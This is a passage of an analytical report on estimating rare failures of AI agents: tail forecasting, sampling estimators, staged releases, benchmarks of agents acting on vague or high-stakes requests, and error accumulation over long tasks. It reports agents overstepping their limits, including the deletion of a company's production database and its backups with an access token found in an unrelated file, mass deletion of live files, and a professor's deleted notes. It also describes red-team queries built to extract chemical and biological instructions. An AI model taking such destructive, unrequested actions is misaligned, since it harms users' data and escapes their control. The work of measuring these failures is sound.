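A test that records only passes and failures misses useful information, because a request that an agent gets wrong once in 1,000 tries usually looks the same on a single run as one it never gets wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this difference in failure probability and use it to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

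They first find the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They can run the query many times and count how often the behaviour occurs or, for a specific output, compute p from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text. Most queries have a very small p, but much of the risk comes from a few with a larger one.

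They then look at how the largest values grow. Let Q(n) be the level of p that only one query in n reaches. Q(100) is roughly the worst value to expect among 100 queries, and Q(90,000) the worst among 90,000. A test with 900 queries shows Q(100) but can't show Q(90,000), so they have to extrapolate. For this they convert each p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. In that pattern, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line as the score rises. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n reaches, then

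log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b.

The method fits a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extends it to the size of the deployment, and converts the resulting score ψ back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In effect, log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by another third gives −2.67 for the worst query in 10,000, or a p of about 0.2%. The forecast is 1.7% for 100,000 queries and 16% for ten million. So if the worst of 1,000 test queries fails once in 10,000 tries, the worst of ten million is forecast to fail about once in six.

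To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to extract instructions from Claude models. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts for the single worst query were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution instead of its top end.

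If a forecast of 1,000 misreadings is off by a factor of ten, the true number could be 100 or 10,000. A developer can still use such a forecast to judge whether a failure is likely to appear in the first week or not for years. Most of these tests also measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the chance of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

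The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when attackers adapt their wording or when people put a model to new uses. For example, Muse will soon come to Meta's smart glasses, according to Engadget. People may well phrase spoken requests differently from typed ones, and a forecast based on typed messages wouldn't cover the spoken ones.

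The extrapolation also works only if the line stays straight beyond the test data. Suppose one request in 100,000 uses a phrasing that the agent always misreads, while nothing similar gives it any trouble. A test of 900 requests has a 99% chance of missing that phrasing, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect it. Ten million requests would include about 100 with that phrasing. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show the extreme tail. Their largest deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while going from 1,000 test queries to ten million actions means extrapolating by a factor of 10,000.

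### Newer ways to measure rare failures

A rare failure can come from a rare request or from an ordinary request that fails only on rare runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton with formalising how to estimate such low probabilities, starting with rare requests. Several papers from 2026 study rare failures on ordinary requests.

Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, 313 harmful requests. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

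Researchers can use importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 samples every time. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence in the altered model's samples counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method matches the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

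*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies models that a developer has trained further to suppress some failure. In its main example, the model should write a comparison of two secret codes that leaks nothing through timing, and it fails if it writes a plain equality test. Two thousand runs typically show no failures.

Reichherzer and colleagues take the change that the extra training made to the model's word probabilities and reverse it, going past the original model until failures become common. In one batch at this amplified setting, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. They then work back to the real model:

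log P(real) ≈ log P(amplified) − slope × distance.

The slope comes from the same batch and is the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the failed outputs rise as the amplification increases. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimated failure rate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, for rates as low as about one in 100,000. Estimating the rate took up to about 1,000 labelled runs, while measuring it directly can take hundreds of thousands.

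Both methods produce estimates that could be too low. A proven bound exists, but it is a lower bound on the failure probability, which is less useful than an upper bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats all the possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every word. The method searches the branches most likely to be harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Since it searches only part of the tree, the true probability of a harmful answer can't be lower than this total. The total can refute a developer's claim that failures are rarer than one in a million, but it can't support such a claim. For an upper bound, the paper relies on counting failures in ordinary samples, which gives roughly the 3/n rule again.

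*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) does give an upper bound, but for a different kind of event. It bounds the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task within a given number of attempts, when the agent has failed every test of every step. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent failed ten tests of each. If any failure sends the agent back to the start, these 40 tests show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same tests support that 1% limit for only ten attempts.

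Misreadings are less forgiving, because one is enough to do damage. This corresponds to a task with a single step, for which the number of clean tests needed is about

log(1/α) × B/η,

where 1 − α is the confidence and η is the acceptable chance of at least one failure in B actions. With 95% confidence, a 5% chance and ten million actions, the formula gives the 600 million tests in the last row of the earlier table.

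| Method | What it gives | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tests and the 3/n rule | An upper bound on the misreading rate over D | Independent draws from the D found in use, and a correct judge |
| Jones and colleagues | A forecast of the worst query and of total risk in a larger deployment | The same distribution in test and use, and a tail that keeps its shape |
| Angell and colleagues | An estimate of the failure rate for one query | Access to the model's weights, a reliable judge, and an altered model that fails in the same ways |
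| Reichherzer and colleagues | An estimate of a specified failure's rate on given prompts | Full word probabilities before and after the extra training, and a slope that holds all the way back |
| Nazeri and colleagues | A proven lower bound on the failure rate for one prompt | Access to the model's internals and a correct judge |
| Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues | An upper bound on the chance of completing a task within B attempts | Success rates in use never exceed those in the tests, whatever has happened so far |

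The last assumption is stronger than it looks, and the tests can't check it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor makes either every attempt in a session succeed or every attempt fail. Each step then succeeds at the same low average rate r, but a two-step task succeeds with probability r instead of r². A phrasing that an agent always misreads is one such factor.

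Methods for single queries can measure how often an agent fails across repeated runs of the same request, but developers still need to sample many different requests because the agent may misread phrasings that were never tested. Suppose a developer could measure p perfectly for each of 3,000 requests drawn from D and found it to be practically zero every time. By the same 3/n rule, the agent could still always misread up to 0.1% of all requests.

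### Using the release as a test

The largest sample of real requests comes from the people who use the agent. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggest that some systems could enter service under less strict requirements, as long as everyone openly treats this as a decision about acceptable risk. Jones and colleagues propose monitoring the highest elicitation probability during a deployment to see how close the model is to an unwanted behaviour and to help forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

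A deployer can also limit how fast the exposure grows. Suppose an agent has a clean record of 3,000 actions and the deployer knows nothing else about it. On Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, its expected misreading rate is one in 3,000, so releasing it for ten million actions at once would produce an expected 3,300 misreadings. If the deployer instead allows another 3,000 actions and then stops to check, the expected number is one. Each further doubling after a clean stage adds one more expected misreading, and about twelve doublings reach ten million. When something goes wrong, the deployer can fix it while few people are using the agent, though the count of clean actions must restart after the fix.

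Doubling a release after enough clean actions only works if someone notices the misreadings. Summer Yue saw hundreds of messages disappear from her inbox and knew at once that something was wrong. A user whose agent archives an unpaid invoice may not find out until a payment reminder arrives, and by then the deployer may have counted that action as clean and doubled the release several times.

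## Are accurate agents more careful when a mistake would be costly?

A deployer who doubles the size of a release after each stage without misreadings is relying on a count that gives a wrongly archived newsletter the same weight as a wrongly deleted database. A good human assistant throws out junk mail without much thought but reads the label twice before shredding a file. If accurate agents are similarly careful, and their mistakes are nearly all minor, they are safer than their average accuracy suggests. Otherwise, a few mistakes that hardly change the average can cause most of the harm.

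Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which one in a thousand is grave.

| | Routine actions | Grave actions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected errors | 999 | 20 |
| Loss per error | 1 | 10,000 |
| Expected loss | 999 | 200,000 |

The agent is 99.9% accurate, and 20 of its roughly 1,000 errors, those on grave actions, cause 99.5% of the harm. Eliminating all the routine errors would raise accuracy to 99.998% and reduce the harm by 0.5%. Halving the error rate on grave actions would remove about half the harm but raise accuracy by only a thousandth of a percentage point. A developer who tracks only accuracy will therefore probably work on the routine errors.

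The result doesn't depend on the 2% assumption. If the agent had the same 0.1% error rate on both kinds of action, it would make one grave error on average, which would still account for 91% of the expected harm. For grave errors to do no more damage in total than routine ones, the agent would have to get grave actions wrong only 0.01% of the time, a tenth of its error rate on routine actions.

Checking every action would lose more than it saves. Suppose that pausing for a check loses one unit of value and catches every error. Pausing before all million actions would lose about five times as much as the harm it prevented. Pausing before only the 1,000 grave ones would lose 1,000 units and prevent a loss of 200,000, but to do this the agent has to tell grave actions from the rest.

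Random testing is a poor way to find out whether an agent takes more care with grave actions. A random sample of 1,000 actions contains one grave action on average, and there is a 98% chance that it includes no grave error. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs to see 3,000 grave actions without an error to show that the grave error rate is below 0.1%, which would mean drawing about three million actions at random. Testing grave actions separately requires far fewer tests, provided someone can identify those actions in advance.

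### Raising the stakes while keeping the task the same

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents behave differently when a mistake would do more harm. Its benchmark, UnderspecBench, appeared in July 2026 and covers DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. It has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a test release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. The tasks that destroy data, for example, are based on the deletion of GitLab's production database in 2017.

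For each family, they wrote one fully explicit request and produced 31 variants by swapping phrases. The variants differ in three ways:

- **Intent** has four levels, from a fully stated action to wording that leaves the agent to judge whether the user wants anything done now.
- **Target** also has four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius** has two levels. The request places the operation either somewhere contained or on a shared or live system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

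This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The files, tools and correct action are the same in every version, so differences in an agent's behaviour come from the wording or chance.

The agents worked in sealed containers and could act without asking for confirmation. After each run, a program compared the state of the system before and after, and checked the differences against a list of what the agent should have changed and left alone. A run was a safe success only if the agent did the intended thing and nothing else. Otherwise, the agent might have acted on the wrong target, exceeded the necessary scope (for example, by deleting the right object with a needlessly sweeping command), or both.

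Ji and colleagues tested five set-ups. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, an open program for running coding agents. They also ran Haiku in Anthropic's Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex. The table gives the pooled results for the clearest and vaguest wording, and for the smaller and larger blast radius. The last three columns cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

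| Change in the request | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, clear to vague | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Target, clear to vague | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Blast radius, small to large | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Vague targets caused by far the most damage. Agents still acted on well over half of those requests, and they were right less than one time in eleven when they did. In the logs, they picked a plausible object from the surroundings and acted on it. Even when the target was clearly named, agents went beyond the necessary scope in nearly a third of the runs where they acted.

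Increasing the damage a mistake could do made almost no difference, with refusals rising from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. The benchmark AgentAbstain likewise found that agents are no more likely to hold back before irreversible actions than before other actions.

The pooled figures slightly understate how much the agents responded to the stakes, because they are weighted towards DeepSeek-v4, which acted 83% of the time whatever the stakes. Three of the other four set-ups acted three to five percentage points less often when the stakes rose, while Codex-5.1-mini in Codex acted slightly more often. Haiku in Claude Code also asked the user questions in more runs, up from 42.0% to 47.1%, a change that Ji and colleagues describe as flat. These changes are small given the difference between a contained mistake and one that spreads through a live system.

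The averages also include clear requests. If a user names the live server and says exactly what to do to it, a careful agent should do it, so we wouldn't expect care to lower the rate of acting on those requests. But a careful agent can also check more before acting, which would have raised the share of safe successes when the stakes were high. That share rose by 0.6 points.

Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something specific to ask about, such as which of three branches the user means, while a larger blast radius signals danger but raises no obvious question. This explanation seems plausible and fits the pattern of questions, but they didn't test it.

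The agents also did worst where mistakes spread furthest. On the seven types of system where an action changes a single, self-contained object, they exceeded the scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Part of this gap comes from the tasks themselves, because a small edit to a shared system can affect everyone who uses it. Ji and colleagues also caution that the highest figure comes from few tasks. Still, a deployer shouldn't assume that an agent's errors are spread evenly between minor and serious actions.

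None of these rates predicts how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The 55.8% to 67.8% in the paper's abstract is the share of runs that crossed at least one boundary, counting only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the share was 27.0% to 46.3%. The prompts were also deliberately hard. Only one version in 32 is fully explicit, and a quarter use the vaguest description of the target. A real workplace would usually offer more context and often a confirmation step. Each task has only one correct answer, so the scoring program may have penalised some defensible choices.

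Most of these limits apply equally to both levels of blast radius, so they don't explain why the agents responded so little to the difference. The choice of models might explain it, since Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models built to be cheap, and a stronger model might respond more to the stakes.

### Whether stronger models do better

Stronger models seem to be less destructive overall. OpenAI tests whether its models preserve users' changes and avoid accidentally destroying data. In realistic browsing and office settings, it found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including unauthorised transactions and deletions. Progress hasn't been steady, because GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more prone than GPT-5.5 to actions that users would strongly object to.

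A lower overall error rate doesn't show that a model is more careful when the stakes are high. If the agent in the million-action example made a tenth as many errors of every kind, total harm would fall by 90%, but its two remaining grave errors would still cause 99.5% of the remaining harm.

Rabanser and colleagues studied how reliability changes as models improve. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents issue refunds and change airline bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

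They scored each model on twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency** (four metrics) is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, chooses the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money.
- **Robustness** (three metrics) is whether it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests.
- **Predictability** (three metrics) is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, whether that confidence separates its successes from its failures, and a combined score for both.
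- **Safety** (two metrics) is how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

Reliability in this sense differs from accuracy. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency of outcome on that task is

(2p − 1)²,

and the metric is the average over all tasks. An agent that solves every task 80% of the time scores 0.36. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the others scores 1. Both are 80% accurate, but users of the consistent agent can learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

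Across two years of releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models did well when the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, but many had trouble with reworded requests.

Some of this depends on what the researchers chose to count. Agents get a third of their consistency score for taking similar steps each time, which many users won't care about. Larger models often scored lower on consistency than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways.

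Newer models' average confidence matches their success rate better than older models' did. But on GAIA, their confidence is hardly any better at distinguishing the tasks they got right from those they got wrong, and some of the latest models are worse at this. An agent that can't tell when it is likely to be wrong can't slow down only at those times. It could still slow down before every action where a mistake would be serious, since that only requires it to recognise the stakes.

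The safety results were more encouraging. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and the most capable model from each company did best. Most violations were mild or moderate, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. So accuracy and restraint can improve together. But the test had only 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks. Even if all 130 were independent and free of violations, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on the violation rate of about one in 43, and repeated runs of the same task provide less information than independent ones. The researchers also relied on a language model to identify violations.

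Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that averaging can't hide rare disasters. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so better consistency can't make up for any decline in it. That seems right, but on their severity scale the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. On this scale, the agent in the million-action example would have a safety score of 0.9997, and its 20 grave errors would account for about 7% of the penalty, although they cause 99.5% of the harm. A deployer would do better to use estimates of the actual losses.

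Completing a task is also weak evidence that an agent was careful. In a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, none of three agents handled all 12 routine tasks both correctly and safely (Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, June 2026). The agents often completed a task while opening data they didn't need or sending it to the wrong people.

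Greater ability can increase the damage. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 tasks in which carrying on regardless would be a mistake. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies up a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often choose one by its name without reading it, then run it and delete every file. On average, the models set out to take the undesirable action in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%.

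Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, set out to do something harmful in 88.8% of tasks but succeeded in only 17.7%. Claude Opus 4, a much stronger model, showed better judgement and tried in only 63.3% of tasks, but it succeeded in 38.9%, more than twice as often as Llama, because it was more capable. Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks in pilot runs until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so the percentages would be much lower for everyday requests. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, anyone who compares a weak agent with a strong one should check whether the weak one was careful or just incompetent.

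### Three deletions in 2026

In benchmarks, researchers decide in advance which actions are dangerous. Three incidents from 2026 show how a routine-sounding request can lead an agent to take a dangerous action.

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. On April 24, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent took nine seconds to delete the production database, which held the live customer data, and its backups.

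Crane had not asked the agent to delete anything. His account appears in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The agent ran into a login credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. A token with narrower permissions could not have deleted the volume.

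When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. The message fits the rest of Crane's account, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model will produce an explanation whenever it is asked for one. Many headlines presented the message as a confession.

PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people who had come to pick up a car. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

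Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, while a deletion ordered by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to both.

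In September, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The developer had asked it to repair software for analysing stock-options data, and had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the files. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to other locations, in this case the live files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted the live files.

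The agent was supposed to delete about 7,300 of the deleted files. The deletion also destroyed the file contents stored by Git, the system that kept the project's earlier versions, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. TechRadar didn't report that the files were recovered. The story comes from a single Reddit post, which had disappeared by the time TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covered it on September 25.

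If the post is accurate, the agent may have understood the request. The developer had told it to leave the originals alone, and it seems to have believed that it was doing so. It misjudged what a command would do, and better guesses about intent would not have prevented that mistake.

In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked a Claude agent to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. The agent deleted his current syllabus and a year's worth of constitutional law notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* quotes a message in which the agent told Baude that it had found one wrong page reference, 485 instead of 484, but had not yet edited the old notes. Baude restored everything from earlier versions saved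 in Dropbox.

All three requests would have sounded routine to a deployer, and renumbering pages would have sounded especially safe. The danger arose partway through, when the agent chose to delete something. So a tester who wants to examine grave cases separately has to sort the agents' actions, because it is hard to tell from the requests which cases will be grave.

How much each user lost depended mainly on backups. Baude recovered everything quickly. PocketOS recovered its data only after days of disruption and with help from its hosting company. The developer with the 48,218 files apparently had no usable copy. To account for the stakes, an agent would have had to check whether a usable backup existed before deleting anything.

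### What incidents can and can't establish

One incident refutes a worst-case guarantee, or any other claim that something can't happen. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

These incidents aren't enough to calculate an error rate. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* records what happened at PocketOS, but nobody has counted how many similar tasks agents completed without trouble. Suppose the three deletions were the only bad ones between April and November. The error rate would be one in 10,000 if agents deleted things 30,000 times in those months, but one in ten million if they did so 30 million times.

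There have certainly been more than three bad deletions, because many users never post about their losses and some haven't noticed them yet. The cases that become public are the ones that make good stories. Baude's post featured an apologetic chatbot and a professor returning from lunch, which helped it draw more than two million views. An agent is unlikely to make the news for quietly deleting the wrong spreadsheet, or for stopping to check before it deletes a database. Three stories about Claude models also don't show that Claude deletes more than its competitors do, since it might just have more users who let it run unattended.

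Incidents are more useful as a source of test cases. Few testers would have thought of filling a test folder with 614 junctions that point to live files, but any developer can now do so and count how often an agent follows them. Ji and colleagues built their benchmark this way, which let them calculate rates, though only for their own prompts.

Hosting companies could better estimate how often agents make mistaken deletions in actual use. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions agents order and how many of those users reverse. This would miss mistakes that users discover after the 48 hours, and it would include some deletions that users wanted at first but then changed their minds about. But the rate would come from real requests, and Railway could calculate it separately for live databases and test copies.

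## Do errors accumulate over a long task?

All three deletions happened partway through a longer job. The agent that deleted 48,218 files got ten of its eleven repair jobs right. An agent that works for hours has many chances to take a bad step, so a low error rate per step can become a high one per task. Risk adds up in a similar way across many separate users, but the steps of one task also affect each other. An early mistake can cause later ones, though a later step can sometimes repair it.

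### If one wrong step ruins the task

Suppose a task takes T steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of success is then

p × p × … × p = pᵀ.

With p = 99%, this is 90% over ten steps and 37% over 100. It falls below one half at 69 steps.

To find how long a task can get before success drops to a target s, set pᵀ = s and take logarithms, which gives T ln(p) = ln(s), so

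T = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a hopeful conclusion from pᵀ, which people often cite as a reason to doubt that agents will ever manage long tasks. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps but can do tasks ten times as long. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the length. Task length can therefore keep growing exponentially while scores on short tests barely move.

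How much high step accuracy helps depends on the success rate the user needs. An agent with 99.9% step accuracy has a 50% chance of finishing a 693-step task, but a user who needs a 99% chance can only give it tasks of up to ten steps.

Sinha and colleagues use the formula as an illustration, and they note that it makes the simplifying assumptions that step accuracy stays constant during a task and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

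### Does the risk stay constant?

The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. METR measures a task's length by how long a person takes to do it, so a step here is a minute of human work.

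A constant hazard rate gives each agent a half-life. If an agent solves half of one-hour tasks, it solves a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks. Under Ord's model, it should have an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Under Ord's model, the success rate should reach 99% for 51-second tasks and 99.9% for five-second tasks.

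People's results didn't fit a constant hazard rate. They solved about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which would predict 6% success at 12 hours, but they solved more than 20% of tasks that long.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which has one extra parameter, k. If T₅₀ is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, the success rate at length t is

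0.5 raised to the power (t / T₅₀)ᵏ.

With k = 1, this is Ord's original model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for three workers who all solve half of the one-hour tasks.

| k | Success at 6 minutes | Success at 10 hours | Longest task at 99% success |
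|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 0.1% | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 (agents) | 84% | 6% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 20% | 0.04 seconds |

If the hazard falls during a task, success rates are higher on very long tasks and lower on short ones than a constant hazard with the same 50% length would predict. For people, k = 0.37 predicts 22% success at 12 hours, which agrees with METR's data. The last column can't be taken literally, since 0.04 seconds isn't long enough to read the task. Ord warns that the curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% task length 20 times as long. It isn't clear from the data which curve is right, so a deployer who needs 99% reliability learns very little from a measured 50% length.

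### Evidence that runs get worse

Researchers who examine individual runs tend to find the opposite trend. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

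Step accuracy also fell during the task. The researchers counted an update as correct if the model added the right number, even if it started from a wrong total, so old errors couldn't lower the score by themselves. When they rewrote the history that the models saw, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with no errors in the history, and it fell further as they planted more errors. Larger models didn't solve this, but models that reason in writing before they answer were largely unaffected by their earlier mistakes. Many current agents run on models of that kind, so this cause of the decline may matter less than it did.

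Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, also concludes that the hazard rises. Across nine mostly older models, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. This is weak evidence of a rising hazard, because the average would fall even if the risk of a first error stayed constant. In tasks such as tracking account balances, one wrong balance can make every later answer wrong, and Mittal notes that accuracy doesn't recover after an error. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are also inconsistent. A step accuracy of 0.61 implies 2% success over eight steps, not the 42% in the paper.

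Mittal's tool-use task is more convincing. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of items, inspecting each one to find the next. GPT-4o-mini always succeeded on chains of four, so if its chance of failing at each step were constant, it should almost always have succeeded on chains of eight. It succeeded on 20% of those and 7% of chains of 16. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 100% at four to 87% at eight and 13% at 16. Each figure seems to come from only about 15 runs, but the drops are too large to be due to chance alone.

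### How both can be true

METR's data record whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong. A "falling hazard" in these data means agents solve more long tasks than their results on shorter ones would predict. This can happen even if every run gets riskier as it continues, as long as some tasks are much easier than others.

Suppose an agent starts 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones. Each task has several stages, and the risk of failure rises with every stage.

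| Stage | Risk, easy task | Risk, hard task | Runs still going (easy + hard) | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% | 500 + 500 | 20.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 495 + 300 | 20.1% |
| 3 | 3% | 60% | 485 + 150 | 16.5% |
| 4 | 4% | 70% | 471 + 60 | 11.5% |

The average risk nearly halves because the hard tasks fail early, so most of the remaining tasks are easy. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, for cases where the hazard differs between tasks but stays constant within each one.

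Tasks do seem to differ this much. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite an earlier result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance, only 2% would succeed all eight times. They also tested ten open models on 396 tasks of their own. Partial-credit scores on software tasks were 0.90 for tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 0.44 for tasks that take two hours or more. On document processing, scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A decay curve measured on one kind of work may therefore be useless for another.

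If this explanation is right, an agent that has worked for three hours without a mistake is probably on one of the easier tasks. That is a good sign for the rest of the job, but it doesn't make the fourth hour safer than the third. Nobody has yet separated the two effects in METR's data, so this is only a possible explanation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls it an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability over such tasks.

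### Repairing mistakes

An agent can make a mistake and then correct it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q. A contaminated run recovers with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

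A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and the share that recovers is r / (r + b). Over a long run, the chance of permanent failure per step is therefore roughly

q × b / (r + b).

The figures below use q = 3% and b = 5%, which Wang, Wen and colleagues chose for illustration.

| Recovery rate per step, r | Share of errors repaired | Runs that haven't failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
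| 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 5% | 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 67% | 44% |
| 25% | 83% | 64% |

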